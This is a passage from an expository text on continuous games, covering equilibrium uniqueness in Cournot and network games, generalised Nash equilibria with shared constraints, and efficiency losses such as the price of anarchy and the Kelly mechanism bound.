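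Every two-player game in which each strategy is a number is aggregative, because the other player's strategy is the total minus one's own. In Example B, $t_i = 3 - 4X + 2x_i$, which rises with $x_i$. At $X = 1$, a transmitter's power can be 0, $\tfrac12$ or 1, and the total is 1 in all three equilibria.

### Cournot competition

In Cournot's model, firm $i$ produces $x_i$ at a cost of $c_i(x_i)$ and sells it at a price $p(X)$ that depends on total output, so

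$$t_i = p(X) + x_i\,p'(X) - c_i'(x_i).$$

Corchón's conditions become $p'(X) < c_i''(x_i)$ and $p'(X) + x_i\,p''(X) \le 0$. The first condition allows marginal cost to fall as output grows, but only more slowly than the price. Hefti's 2017 paper shows that when firms are identical, the first condition alone rules out asymmetric equilibria.

The second inequality excludes some ordinary markets. In an example by von Mouche and Quartieri, two firms face the price $1/(1+X)$ and pay $\tfrac1{100}$ per unit. A firm's best response rises from 16 to 21 when its rival's output rises from 3 to 8. In 1982, Frederic Murphy, Hanif Sherali and Allen Soyster proved a uniqueness theorem that covers this market. It requires a strictly falling price, convex costs and concave industry revenue $p(X)X$, and either the revenue must be strictly concave or every cost must be strictly convex. Their proof used mathematical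 programming. *Cournot Equilibrium Uniqueness in Case of Concave Industry Revenue* (von Mouche and Quartieri, 2015) later gave a simple proof.

Charles Kolstad and Lars Mathiesen used index theory in 1987, and Gérard Gaudet and Stephen Salant reached a similar result by elementary means in 1991. To see how the index relates to the total, let $a_i$ be the rate at which $t_i$ changes with $x_i$ when $X$ is fixed, and $b_i$ the rate at which it changes with $X$ when $x_i$ is fixed. For the firms that produce something,

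$$\det(-J) = \prod_i(-a_i)\,\Bigl(1 + \sum_i \frac{b_i}{a_i}\Bigr).$$

If every $a_i$ is negative, the index is $+1$ exactly when the sum of $-b_i/a_i$ is less than one. Each term is the slope of firm $i$'s chosen output as a function of the supposed total. So the index is positive when the curve of total chosen output crosses the diagonal from above. In Example A, every $a_i$ and $b_i$ is $-1$, and the formula gives $n + 1$ again.

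Von Mouche and Quartieri constructed a two-firm market in which this sum is exactly one. The determinant is zero, so Gaudet and Salant's test fails. But industry revenue is concave and both firms' cost functions are strictly convex, so the equilibrium, $(2,0)$, is unique.

Ewerhart (2014), in *Cournot games with biconcave demand*, brought many of these results together. The price is $(\alpha,\beta)$-biconcave if $p^\alpha$ is a concave function of $X^\beta$, with a logarithm in place of any power of zero. This description applies for $\alpha \ge 0$, the case in the theorem. von Mouche (2025), in *On Cournot Oligopolies with a Biconcave Price Function*, restates the result. Price and costs must be smooth, price must never rise with output, and costs must never fall. There is exactly one equilibrium if the price is $(\alpha,\beta)$-biconcave with $0 \le \alpha \le 1$ and $\alpha + \beta \le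 1$, and

$$(\alpha + \beta)\,p'(X) < c_i''(x_i)$$

for all outputs $x_i \le X$ at which the price is positive. Further conditions keep firms from producing without limit and rule out equilibria at a price of zero.

| $(\alpha,\beta)$ | Condition on the price | Condition on costs |
|---|---|---|
| $(1,-1)$ | Industry revenue is concave | $c_i'' > 0$ |
| $(0,0)$ | The elasticity $Xp'(X)/p(X)$ never rises | $c_i'' > 0$ |
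| $(0,1)$ | $\log p$ is concave | $c_i'' > p'$ |
| $(1,0)$ | $Xp'(X)$ never rises | $c_i'' > p'$ |

A larger $\alpha + \beta$ makes the condition on the price stricter and the condition on the costs weaker. In an example by von Mouche, the price is $1 - 2X$ until it reaches zero, and each firm's cost is $\tfrac23x_i/(1 + x_i)$. Marginal cost falls by at most $\tfrac43$ per unit, while the price falls by 2 per unit, so the equilibrium is unique.

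The theorem also covers games whose payoffs are not concave. Suppose each firm produces between 0 and 3 units at no cost and the price is $e^{-X}$. Profit is $x_ie^{-X}$, and its second derivative in $x_i$ is positive when $x_i > 2$, so both Rosen's condition and the P-matrix test fail. But $\log p = -X$ is concave, and each firm's best output is 1 whatever the others produce.

Von Mouche reports that he found Ewerhart's uniqueness proof too difficult to check in every detail, and he proves his own variant separately. The variant does not allow upper limits on output, but it does allow industry revenue to jump at zero. This happens when the price is $1/X$, which gives the payoffs of the simplest Tullock contest. If the price is $1/X^2$ and costs are convex and strictly increasing, a game with three or more firms has a unique equilibrium, and a game with two firms has none.

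### Network games

In many games, players respond to some opponents more than others. Parise and Ozdaglar describe these influences by a matrix $G$ of non-negative numbers, where $G_{ij}$ is the weight of player $j$'s strategy in the sum that affects player $i$. Let $\kappa_1$ be the smallest curvature of any player's cost in their own strategy, and $\kappa_2$ the largest effect of the weighted sum on any player's marginal cost. Their conditions all have the form

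$$\kappa_1 > \kappa_2\,w(G),$$

but they measure the network, $w(G)$, in different ways.

| Measure $w(G)$ | Where the condition ensures uniqueness | Value when all $n$ players affect one another with weight 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral norm, the most by which $G$ can lengthen a vector | Any network | $n - 1$ |
| Largest row sum, the most total influence on one player | Any network | $n - 1$ |
| Size of the smallest eigenvalue | Symmetric networks in which players do less when their neighbours do more, with one number per player or the same response matrix for all | 1 |

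Example A has $\kappa_1 = 2$ and $\kappa_2 = 1$, so the norm and row-sum conditions prove uniqueness only for two players, but the smallest-eigenvalue condition proves it for any number of players. In Example B with interference rate $c$, all three conditions require $c < 2$, as does the Jacobian test.

In a symmetric network, the smallest-eigenvalue condition is never stricter than the norm condition, which is never stricter than the row-sum condition. The first two are equally strict if the players form two groups and affect only members of the other group, because one group can then do more while the other does less.

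The row sum is more useful than the spectral norm when influence runs one way. If one of $n$ players affects all the others with weight 1 and there is no other influence, the largest row sum is 1 however many players there are, but the spectral norm is $\sqrt{n-1}$. In a four-player network with a dominant trendsetter, where players do more when their neighbours do, Parise and Ozdaglar's row-sum condition allows a response strength of up to 0.833, while the spectral-norm condition allows up to 0.574.

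Either the norm or the row-sum condition also ensures that repeated best responses converge, because it makes the best-response map a contraction in suitable units. The eigenvalue condition ensures convergence only when players adjust gradually, and only under further assumptions.

All these conditions can be much stricter than necessary. In Parise and Ozdaglar's model of a race, two players choose efforts between 1 and 5, and the best response to an effort of $z$ is $1 + \gamma z(5 - z)$, capped at 5. The conditions guarantee uniqueness for $\gamma < 0.2$, but a second and third equilibrium appear only when $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.487.

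### Comparing the tests

When each strategy is a number from an interval, every game that passes the Jacobian test for diagonal strict concavity also passes the P-matrix test, because positive weights don't change the signs of the principal minors of $-J$ and negative definiteness makes them all positive. But diagonal strict concavity also works for other convex strategy sets, such as divisions of a budget, where the P-matrix test does not apply. Every game in the last column below has exactly one equilibrium.

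| Test | What it requires | A game that passes | A game that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant diagonal | Interval strategies, and less influence from all the others together than from the player's own strategy | Example A with two players | Example A with three players |
| Diagonal strict concavity | Convex strategy sets, and one set of weights that works for every two profiles | Example A with any number of players | The three factories |
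| P-matrix | Interval strategies, and positive principal minors at every profile | The three factories | Firms facing the price $e^{-X}$ |
| Index | Continuous best responses, and a positive determinant at every equilibrium | Firms facing the price $e^{-X}$ | The two-firm market with equilibrium $(2,0)$ |
| Adding up choices for a supposed total | Payoffs that depend only on one's own strategy and the total, and choices that add up to the supposed total only once | Firms facing the price $e^{-X}$ | The three factories, whose payoffs depend on who produces |

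## Strategy sets that depend on what others choose

The uniqueness tests so far apply when each player chooses from a fixed set, whatever the others do. But if two researchers share a grant, the amount that one can claim depends on how much the other claims. Such a limit is called a shared constraint, and a game with one can have infinitely many equilibria even when it meets Rosen's condition.

### Dividing one unit of a good

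Suppose two players divide one unit of a good. Player $i$ takes a share $a_i \ge 0$, the shares must satisfy $a_1 + a_2 \le 1$, and the payoffs are

$$u_1 = 2\sqrt{a_1}, \qquad u_2 = \sqrt{a_2}.$$

The good could be grant money or, as Altman and colleagues also suggest, time on a communication channel. If some is left over, either player can gain by taking more. If nothing is left over, neither player can take more, and neither gains by taking less. Every division that uses the whole unit is therefore an equilibrium, including the two that give everything to one player.

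Let $C_i(x_{-i})$ be the set of strategies open to player $i$ when the others choose $x_{-i}$. In this game, $C_1(a_2) = [0, 1 - a_2]$. A generalised Nash equilibrium is a profile $x^*$ in which every $x_i^*$ belongs to $C_i(x_{-i}^*)$ and no player can gain by switching to another strategy in that set.

This definition leaves open what happens if the players claim 0.8 and 0.5. Something outside the game, such as a referee or a physical limit, has to prevent such claims. If instead each player may claim any share, but both get nothing when the claims add up to more than one, the strategy sets are fixed and every full division is still an equilibrium. Both players claiming everything is also an equilibrium, since neither can get a positive share by claiming less.

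### Debreu's theorem

Debreu's 1952 theorem allows each player's constraint to be different. Dasgupta and Maskin (2015), in *Debreu's social equilibrium existence theorem*, state it as follows.

**Theorem (Debreu).** A game with finitely many players has a generalised Nash equilibrium if, for every player $i$,

- the set $X_i$ of all strategies is a non-empty, compact and convex set in a Euclidean space,
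- the payoff $u_i$ is continuous in the whole profile and quasi-concave in $x_i$, and
- the set $C_i(x_{-i})$ is a non-empty, convex subset of $X_i$ for every $x_{-i}$, and it varies continuously with $x_{-i}$.

If $C_i(x_{-i}) = X_i$ for every $i$ and $x_{-i}$, this theorem becomes the existence theorem for fixed strategy sets. It therefore includes Nash's theorem for finite games, as Debreu (2013) notes in *A social equilibrium existence theorem*, a reprint of the 1952 paper.

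Continuity of a set-valued map has two parts. The first is a closed graph, as in Kakutani's theorem. The second is lower hemicontinuity, which means that if a strategy $z$ is available to player $i$ and the others change their choices slightly, some strategy close to $z$ must still be available.

The proof for fixed strategy sets carries over, except for the step showing that the graph of best responses is closed. That step compares a sequence of best responses with a single alternative $z$, which may now be permitted for player $i$ in the limit but not for the terms of the sequence. Lower hemicontinuity of $C_i$ provides permitted strategies $z^k \to z$ to use instead, and the closed graph of $C_i$ ensures that the limit of the best responses is permitted.

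Without lower hemicontinuity, there may be no equilibrium. Suppose a factory chooses a discharge $x_1$ in $[0,1]$ and earns $x_1$, while an inspector chooses how much time to spend there, $x_2$ in $[0,1]$, and earns $-(x_2 - x_1)^2$. The factory may discharge any amount if the inspector stays away, but must discharge nothing if the inspector visits. If the inspector stays away, the factory discharges 1, and the inspector would rather visit. If the inspector visits, the factory discharges nothing, and the inspector would rather stay away. All the theorem's other conditions hold. Lower hemicontinuity fails at $x_2 = 0$, where a discharge of 1 is permitted, because any visit, however short, rules out every discharge near 1.

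The condition that $C_i(x_{-i})$ is never empty also matters. In an example from *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2025), two players each choose a number in $[0,1]$ and want it to be as small as possible. A player may choose any number if the other's number is at least $\tfrac12$, and has no permitted choice otherwise. In an equilibrium, both numbers would have to be at least $\tfrac12$, but each player would then switch to 0, so there is no equilibrium. If each player instead had to keep both numbers at least $\tfrac12$, then $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ would be an equilibrium.

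### Prices in a competitive economy

Arrow and Debreu (1954) used the theorem in *Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy* to prove that a competitive economy has prices at which no good is in short supply. In their game, firms choose production plans to maximise profit. Consumers choose what to buy and how much to work, within a budget that depends on prices and on the firms' profits. A fictitious "market participant" chooses non-negative prices that add up to one, and earns the value of demand minus supply at those prices. In equilibrium consumers spend their whole income, so this value is zero. If demand exceeded supply for some good, the market participant could earn a positive amount by setting that good's price to one and all others to zero. So no good is in short supply, and any good in surplus has a price of zero.

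Lower hemicontinuity of the budgets is the hardest condition to meet. A consumer who owns only a loaf of bread can afford at most one loaf if bread has any positive price, but can take any number if it is free. Arrow and Debreu's first theorem excludes such cases by assuming that everyone can meet their needs from their initial holdings and still have some of every good left to trade. They called this assumption "clearly unrealistic". Their second theorem requires only that everyone can supply some productive type of labour, but adds assumptions about production and tastes.

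### Normalised equilibrium

The division game has infinitely many equilibria, and Debreu's theorem does not single one out. In 1965, Rosen gave a way to select one in games where all players face the same convex set $C$ of feasible profiles.

He compared the players' shadow prices. A player's shadow price for a constraint is the rate at which that player's payoff would rise if the constraint were relaxed slightly for that player alone. In the division game it is the slope of the payoff, $1/\sqrt{a_1}$ for player 1 and $1/(2\sqrt{a_2})$ for player 2. Given positive weights $r_1, \dots, r_n$, an equilibrium is normalised if each constraint has a single number $\lambda \ge 0$ such that every player $i$'s shadow price for it is $\lambda/r_i$. Doubling one player's weight while the others stay fixed therefore halves that player's shadow price relative to theirs.

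For the division game, the condition is

$$\frac{r_1}{\sqrt{a_1}} = \frac{r_2}{2\sqrt{a_2}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad a_1 = \frac{4r_1^2}{4r_1^2 + r_2^2}.$$

| Weights $(r_1, r_2)$ | Division $(a_1, a_2)$ | Shadow prices | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (0.8, 0.2) | 1.118 and 1.118 | 2.236 |
| (1, 2) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.414 and 0.707 | 2.121 |
| (1, 4) | (0.2, 0.8) | 2.236 and 0.559 | 1.789 |

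Every division is normalised for some weights except the two in which one player gets everything, because there the other player's payoff has an infinite slope at zero.

With equal weights, the normalised equilibrium is also the social optimum, because each payoff depends only on the player's own share and the total is largest when an extra bit of the good is worth the same to both players. This does not carry over to games in which players affect one another's payoffs. Suppose the two players in Example A may fish at most 7 hours between them. When they use the whole quota, the slope of player $i$'s payoff is $5 - x_i$, so every split that gives neither player more than 5 hours is an equilibrium. With equal weights, the normalised equilibrium is 3.5 hours each, with a total payoff of 35. The social optimum is still 3 hours each, with a total of 36.

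**Theorem (Rosen).** Suppose the feasible set $C$ is compact, convex and defined by concave constraint functions, and some profile in $C$ satisfies every nonlinear constraint strictly. Suppose also that each player's payoff is continuous, and is concave and continuously differentiable in that player's own strategy. Then a normalised equilibrium exists for every list of positive weights, and it is unique for any such list with which the game is diagonally strictly concave on $C$.

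Flam and Ruszczynski (1994), in *Noncooperative Convex Games*, gave a short proof of existence for equal weights, and it works for any positive weights. Starting from a profile $x$, find the profiles $y$ in $C$ that maximise

$$\sum_i r_i\,u_i(y_i, x_{-i}).$$

For a given profile $x$, the players' payoffs are combined into a weighted sum, which is maximised over profiles $y$ in the shared feasible set $C$. The term for player $i$ has weight $r_i$ and is that player's payoff when player $i$ switches from $x_i$ to $y_i$ and the others stay at $x$. The maximisers form a convex set because a weighted sum of concave functions is concave, and Kakutani's theorem gives a profile $x^*$ that is one of its own maximisers. No player can gain by moving alone from $x^*$, because a permitted move leads to another profile in $C$ and a gain would raise the sum. There is only one maximisation, so each constraint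 has a single multiplier $\lambda$. Dividing player $i$'s first-order condition by $r_i$ gives that player's shadow price, $\lambda/r_i$.

The same maximisation leads to a variational inequality,

$$\sum_i r_i\,\langle \nabla_i u_i(x^*),\ y_i - x_i^*\rangle \le 0 \quad \text{for every } y \in C,$$

which is why many papers call $x^*$ a variational equilibrium. If two profiles satisfied this inequality with the same weights, adding their inequalities would contradict diagonal strict concavity, as in the proof for separate strategy sets.

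The earlier proof ruled out a second equilibrium for any weights. It relied on each player being able to move alone towards the other equilibrium, and not gaining by doing so. That step fails in the division game because player 2 cannot go from 0.2 to 0.5 while player 1 stays at 0.8. The game has infinitely many equilibria even though it is diagonally strictly concave for all positive weights.

An equilibrium that is not normalised satisfies only a quasi-variational inequality, in which $y_i$ ranges over $C_i(x_{-i}^*)$, so the set of alternatives depends on the solution itself. Kapron and Samieefar (2024) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Variational Inequalities and Applications in Game Theory* that approximating a solution to a variational or quasi-variational inequality is, in the worst case, as hard as approximating a Nash equilibrium of a finite game.

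### Who would set the weights?

One answer is for a planner to sell shares of the scarce good at a fixed price per unit. Suppose the payoffs in the division game are in money. If both players pay 1.118 per unit, player 1 buys 0.8 and player 2 buys 0.2. If player 1 pays 1.414 per unit and player 2 pays 0.707, each buys half. Giving player 2 a weight of 2 is therefore the same as a 50% discount for that player.

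Altman and colleagues found a similar connection in the Kelly mechanism, where players bid for shares. If player $i$ pays $b_i/r_i$ instead of the bid $b_i$, and everyone bids a positive amount, the equilibrium shares are the normalised equilibrium with weights $r$ of a division game. The payoffs in that game have slopes $(1 - a_i)U_i'(a_i)$ instead of $U_i'(a_i)$, because bidders account for their own effect on the price.

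Bongarti and Hintermüller (2025), in *Structure versus regularity of set-valued maps in convex generalized Nash equilibrium problems*, describe the weights as a "multiplier bias" that selects one equilibrium among many. They restate Rosen's result that raising one player's weight while keeping the others fixed moves that player's strategy in a direction in which their payoff is increasing.

Without a planner, the case for a normalised equilibrium is weak. At $(0.6, 0.4)$ neither player can gain alone, and neither has a reason to care about the other's shadow price. If player 1 claims first and takes everything, the players end up at $(1,0)$, which is not normalised for any weights. The equilibrium that equal weights select also depends on the units of the payoffs. Doubling player 2's payoff leaves the set of equilibria unchanged but moves the selected equilibrium from $(0.8, 0.2)$ to $(0.5,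 0.5)$.

Algorithms that find a normalised equilibrium also tend to require someone to act as planner. In Flam and Ruszczynski's 1994 method, a coordinating agent proposes profiles to the players. In their 2008 paper, *Finding Normalized Equilibrium in Convex-Concave Games*, the players keep some freedom of choice, but enforcing the shared constraints still takes repeated coordination. A normalised equilibrium is therefore a reasonable prediction where a market or regulator charges the players for the constraint in known proportions. In other settings, its main advantage is that it is easier to compute than the full set of equilibria.

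### Feasible sets that are not convex

Rosen's theorem requires a convex feasible set, which rules out some simple constraints. Suppose two players choose numbers in $[0,1]$ with $x_1x_2 \le 0.15$. The profiles $(1, 0.15)$ and $(0.15, 1)$ are feasible, but their midpoint is not. For any fixed $x_2$, however, the permitted values of $x_1$ form an interval.

Jordan and Kamgarpour assume only this weaker kind of convexity. They write each constraint as $c_j(x) \ge \alpha_j$, with $c_j$ concave in each player's strategy separately. They also assume that, at every feasible profile, each player has a direction of movement that loosens all the binding constraints at once. One of their examples is the region

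$$\tfrac1{111} \le \left(x_1 - \tfrac12\right)\left(x_2 - \tfrac12\right) \le \tfrac1{11}$$

in the unit square. It consists of two separate pieces, so Rosen's theorem does not apply. Debreu's theorem does not apply either, because player 2 has no permitted response to $x_1 = \tfrac12$.

For two players who each choose one number, these assumptions do guarantee an equilibrium. To show this, we consider one connected piece of the feasible set. If best responses are unique, we can let player 2 respond to $x_1$ and player 1 then respond to player 2. The new $x_1$ is a continuous function of the old one, from an interval to itself. This function has a fixed point by the one-dimensional case of Brouwer's theorem, and that point gives an equilibrium. If best responses are not unique, we can subtract a small multiple of $x_i^2$ from each player $i$'s payoff and let the multiple shrink to zero.

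Jordan and Kamgarpour state their existence theorem for any number of players and dimensions, but it fails when strategies have two dimensions. Suppose each player chooses a point in a disc of radius 2, and the points $x$ and $y$ must satisfy $\langle x, y\rangle \ge 1$. Let $R$ be an anticlockwise rotation by 45°, and let the payoffs be $\langle x, Ry\rangle$ and $\langle y, Rx\rangle$. A best response is always on the edge of the disc. When both points are on the edge, the constraint allows an angle of 45° between them, so each player wants to be exactly 45° anticlockwise from the other. Both can't be, so there is no equilibrium. Yet the payoffs and the constraint are linear in each player's own strategy, and either player can loosen the constraint by moving in the direction of the other's point.

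The proof fails here because it requires each connected piece of the feasible set to be contractible, meaning it can shrink continuously to a point without leaving itself. In this example, the feasible pairs can rotate together all the way around the origin, and the set, like a ring, cannot shrink to a point in this way.

Potential games avoid the problem. Maximising a continuous potential over a compact feasible set still gives an equilibrium, because any permitted move by one player stays in that set. For these games, Jordan and Kamgarpour designed an algorithm in which each player repeatedly takes a small step up the slope of

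$$u_i(x) + \eta \sum_j \log\bigl(c_j(x) - \alpha_j\bigr),$$

where $\eta$ is a small positive number. The logarithms fall without limit near the edge of the feasible set, and the steps get smaller there, so the players never leave it. They do not need to see one another's strategies, only the slopes of their own payoffs and the values and slopes of the constraints.

Under further smoothness and boundary conditions, the players reach an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium, where no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by a permitted move, at some point in the first $O(\varepsilon^{-3})$ steps. Without shared constraints, a comparable method takes $O(\varepsilon^{-2})$ steps. The players must start strictly inside the feasible set, and finding any feasible profile can be NP-hard. In one simulation, five players sent traffic through a network with capacity limits on two links, and the amounts they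 could gain by deviating fell towards zero without the traffic ever exceeding the limits.

### Strategies that are functions

In a December 2025 paper, Bongarti and Hintermüller study strategies that are functions, such as the amount of energy a supplier delivers at each place and time. Such a strategy is a point in a Banach space, which may have infinitely many dimensions. Lower hemicontinuity is often difficult to check there, especially when physical equations link the players' choices, so Bongarti and Hintermüller instead require the constraint map to have a convex graph. They still assume that strategy sets are compact and convex, and that costs are continuous and convex in the player's own strategy.

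Their proof is valid when all players share one convex feasible set. Like Nikaidô and Isoda, they add up the players' gains from switching alone, and they don't use the graph of best responses. Their theorem also allows a different constraint for each player, but it is false in that generality. For example, the game in which each player may choose a number only if the other's is at least $\tfrac12$ satisfies the theorem's assumptions but has no equilibrium. The proof assumes that whenever some player can gain, there is an improvement that leaves everyone's constraints satisfied. That is false in this game, because a player who switches to 0 leaves the other with no permitted choice.

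Bongarti and Hintermüller also extend Rosen's uniqueness result to Banach spaces for games with a shared convex set. As in Rosen's result, the game has exactly one normalised equilibrium for each set of weights that makes it diagonally strictly concave.

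## The social optimum and the equilibrium

When two players divide one unit of a good, the normalised equilibrium with equal weights is also the social optimum, because each player's payoff depends only on their own share. In most games, players also affect one another's payoffs, so an equilibrium usually gives a lower total payoff than the social optimum.

### The externality

Let $W(x) = u_1(x) + \dots + u_n(x)$ be the total payoff. If player $i$ changes strategy slightly, the total changes at the rate

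$$\nabla_i W(x) = \nabla_i u_i(x) + \sum_{j \ne i} \nabla_i u_j(x).$$

The sum on the right is player $i$'s externality, the effect of the player's choice on everyone else's payoffs. A player who cares only about $u_i$ ignores it. For every player, $\nabla_i u_i$ is zero at an interior equilibrium, while $\nabla_i u_i$ and the externality sum to zero at an interior optimum. An interior profile can therefore be both only if every externality is zero there.

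In Example A, an extra hour of fishing lowers the others' total payoff by their combined effort. At $(4,4)$ it adds nothing to the player's own payoff but lowers the other player's by 4, so both fish too much. If the externality is positive, players do too little. Suppose two neighbours each choose a contribution $x_i$ in $[0,1]$ and earn $4x_j - x_i^2$. Each does best by contributing nothing, whatever the other does, so both earn zero. If both contributed 1, each would earn 3. This game passes Rosen's test and every other uniqueness test for interval strategies, so the conditions that guarantee a single equilibrium don't limit how inefficient that equilibrium can be.

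### Dubey's theorem

An equilibrium that doesn't maximize the total payoff can still be Pareto efficient, but in smooth games interior equilibria usually aren't. Suppose two players each choose a number, and each player's choice has a non-zero effect on the other's payoff at an interior equilibrium. Let both move by a small amount $t$ in the direction that helps the other. Each player gains an amount proportional to $t$ from the other's move and loses only an amount proportional to $t^2$ from their own, because the slope of each player's payoff with respect to their own choice is zero at the equilibrium. Both are therefore better off when $t$ is small enough. In Example A, if both players cut their effort from 4 to $4-t$, each earns $16 + 4t - 2t^2$.

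Dubey (1983), in *Inefficiency of Nash Equilibria*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1986, proved the general result.

**Theorem (Dubey).** Suppose the strategy sets are simplices, such as intervals, and payoffs have continuous second derivatives. For generic payoffs, the game has at most finitely many Nash equilibria, and at every Pareto efficient equilibrium at least one player's strategy is a vertex of their strategy set.

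"Generic" means that the result holds on an open and dense set of games. An arbitrarily small change to the payoffs can bring any game into this set, and a game already in the set stays there if the change is small enough. A vertex of an interval is an endpoint, and a vertex of the set of mixed strategies in a finite game is a pure strategy.

The proof works by counting equations and unknowns. Suppose the players choose $r$ numbers in all. At an interior equilibrium, the derivative of each player's payoff with respect to each of that player's own numbers is zero, which gives $r$ equations. If the equilibrium is also efficient, some weighted sum of the players' full payoff gradients is zero, with weights that are non-negative and not all zero. This adds at least one more equation, and a system of $r+1$ or more equations in $r$ unknowns generically has no solution.

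The theorem has exceptions, such as the matching game, in which both players earn $-(x_1 - x_2)^2$ and all of the infinitely many equilibria are efficient. Games in which all players share one payoff are always exceptions, so a result that holds for generic smooth games can't be assumed to hold for them.

Corner equilibria can be efficient without any such coincidence. In an example that Dubey credits to J. D. Rogawski, each of two players controls one coordinate of a point in the unit square and wants the point to be close to a personal target. If the targets are $(0.2, 0.7)$ and $(0.6, 0.4)$, the equilibrium is $(0.2, 0.4)$, which is inefficient because moving towards the line between the targets brings the point closer to both. If the targets are instead outside the square, at $(1.5, 0.3)$ and $(1.6, 0.6)$, the equilibrium is $(1, 0.6)$. This is the point of the square closest to player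 2's target, so any move would make player 2 worse off. The equilibrium is therefore efficient, and it stays efficient if the targets move slightly. But if payoffs are minus the squared distances, the social optimum is $(1, 0.45)$.

At a corner, an externality may only push a player harder against a limit. At $(1,0)$ in Example B, the silent transmitter's own slope is $-1$ and its externality is $-4$. Both push towards less power, but its power is already zero. The active transmitter's own slope is 1 and its externality is zero, because the other transmitter is silent. In the game between the neighbours, by contrast, the externality pushes away from the corner, and the equilibrium is inefficient.

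### The loss in Example A and a tax that removes it

Dubey's theorem does not tell us how large the loss is. In Example A the total payoff is $X(12 - X)$, where $X$ is total effort. It is highest at $X = 6$, where it equals 36. In equilibrium $X = 12n/(n+1)$, so the total payoff is

$$\frac{144n}{(n+1)^2}, \quad\text{a fraction}\quad \frac{4n}{(n+1)^2} \quad\text{of the optimum.}$$

| Players | Total effort | Total payoff | Fraction of the optimum | Tax per hour that restores the optimum |
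|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 36 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 32 | 0.889 | 3 |
| 5 | 10 | 20 | 0.556 | 4.80 |
| 10 | 10.9 | 11.9 | 0.331 | 5.40 |
| 100 | 11.9 | 1.4 | 0.039 | 5.94 |

To derive the tax, suppose each player pays $\tau$ per hour. A player's slope is then $12 - \tau - X - x_i$. Setting it to zero for all players gives $X = n(12-\tau)/(n+1)$, which equals 6 when

$$\tau = \frac{6(n-1)}{n}.$$

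This charge equals the others' total effort at the optimum, so it equals the harm that an extra hour does there. Economists call such a charge a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou.

With two players and a tax of 3 per hour, each fishes 3 hours, earns 18 and pays 9 in tax. Each keeps 9, less than the 16 they earn without a tax, so the players benefit only if they get the revenue back. If the authority divides the revenue equally, each player recovers $1/n$ of their own tax, which weakens the incentive to fish less. The correct tax is then 6 per hour, whatever the number of players.

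To set the tax, the authority must observe everyone's hours and know how the return depends on total effort. Small errors in the tax reduce the total payoff only slightly, because that payoff is $36 - (X-6)^2$. With two players, a tax of 2 instead of 3 lowers the total from 36 to about 35.6.

The authority needs to know much more if the players differ, because it has to know each player's costs. Suppose an hour of fishing costs three players 0, 3 and 9. At the optimum, only the first player fishes, for 6 hours, and harms nobody, so that player's tax should be zero. The second player stays ashore only if the tax is at least 3 per hour, so a single rate for all players can't achieve the optimum.

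The authority could charge each player for the harm at the actual profile, which is $x_iS$ if the others fish $S$ hours in total, instead of charging a fixed rate. Player $i$ then earns $W(x) - S(12 - S)$, the total payoff minus what the others would earn without player $i$. This makes the total payoff a potential, and every division of 6 hours among the players is an equilibrium. *Engineering Social Optimality via Utility Shaping in Non-Cooperative Games* (2025) uses the same principle to reshape the payoffs of players with incomplete information. The reshaped game is concave with total welfare as its potential, and its unique equilibrium is the social optimum.

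### Example B and the price of stability

In Example B the total payoff is

$$W(x) = 3(x_1 + x_2) - x_1^2 - x_2^2 - 8x_1x_2.$$

The total payoff reaches its maximum on the square, 2, at the two corner equilibria, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The symmetric equilibrium yields only $\tfrac12$, a quarter of the optimum. Proving that an equilibrium exists therefore does not show how close its total payoff is to the optimum.

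Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (1999), in *Worst-case Equilibria*, proposed using a ratio to compare the worst equilibrium with the social optimum. Papadimitriou later named this ratio the price of anarchy. The price of stability compares the best equilibrium with the optimum. *Nash Equilibria in Auctions with Pacing Strategies* (2026) describes it as the loss that remains when a benevolent coordinator can choose the equilibrium. In Example B the price of anarchy is $\tfrac14$ and the price of stability is 1. In Example A the two are equal because the game has only one equilibrium. Many papers divide the optimal payoff by the equilibrium payoff instead, so a 25% loss appears as $\tfrac43$.

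The total payoff in Example B is not jointly concave in the two powers, because its matrix of second derivatives has eigenvalues $-10$ and $6$. The first-order conditions for an optimum therefore also hold at a saddle point, $(0.3, 0.3)$, where the total is only 0.9.

This limits what a corrective tax can do. If each transmitter pays for the harm it causes at the actual profile, its best response becomes $(3 - 8x_j)/2$, clipped at 0 and 1. The corners are still equilibria, but so is $(0.3, 0.3)$, where the total is 45% of the optimum. To reach the optimum, a regulator would also have to steer the transmitters to a corner.

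### The 25% bound for the Kelly mechanism

A worst-case bound limits the loss for a whole class of games. Example A with many players shows that no useful bound covers all monotone games, so researchers look for bounds on narrower classes. *Decentralized Multi-product Pricing* (2026), for instance, writes both the equilibrium revenue and the highest possible revenue as quadratic forms in the demand intercepts, so finding the worst ratio over all intercepts is an eigenvalue problem.

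The best-known bound for a concave game concerns the Kelly mechanism, in which bidders receive shares of a good in proportion to their bids and pay what they bid. *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game* (Johari and Tsitsiklis, 2004) proves that the total value of the bidders' shares at equilibrium, measured in money, is always at least three quarters of the highest possible total. Payments cancel out because the seller gains what the bidders pay. A short version of the proof, close to one in *A Unified Framework for Uniform-Price Resource Allocation Mechanisms* (Caragiannis, Fotakis and Skoulakis, 2026), has two steps.

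Let $\beta_i$ be bidder $i$'s equilibrium share, $g_i = U_i'(\beta_i)$ the slope of that bidder's value function at $\beta_i$, and $T$ the sum of the bids. The first-order conditions are $(1-\beta_i)g_i = T$ for every bidder with a positive share and $g_i \le T$ for the rest.

1. Linear values are the worst case. Let $c_i = U_i(\beta_i) - g_i\beta_i$, which is not negative if $U_i$ is concave and $U_i(0) \ge 0$. The equilibrium value is $\sum_i c_i + \sum_i g_i\beta_i$. A concave function never rises above its tangent, so the optimal value is at most $\sum_i c_i + \max_i g_i$. Removing $\sum_i c_i$ from both can only lower the ratio, which is therefore at least $\sum_i g_i\beta_i / \max_i g_i$.
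2. Choose the unit of money so that the largest slope is 1, and let $s$ be the share of a bidder who has it. Then $T = 1 - s$, and every other bidder with a positive share has $g_i = (1-s)/(1-\beta_i) \ge 1-s$. The ratio is therefore at least

$$s + (1-s)^2 = \tfrac34 + \left(s - \tfrac12\right)^2 \ge \tfrac34.$$

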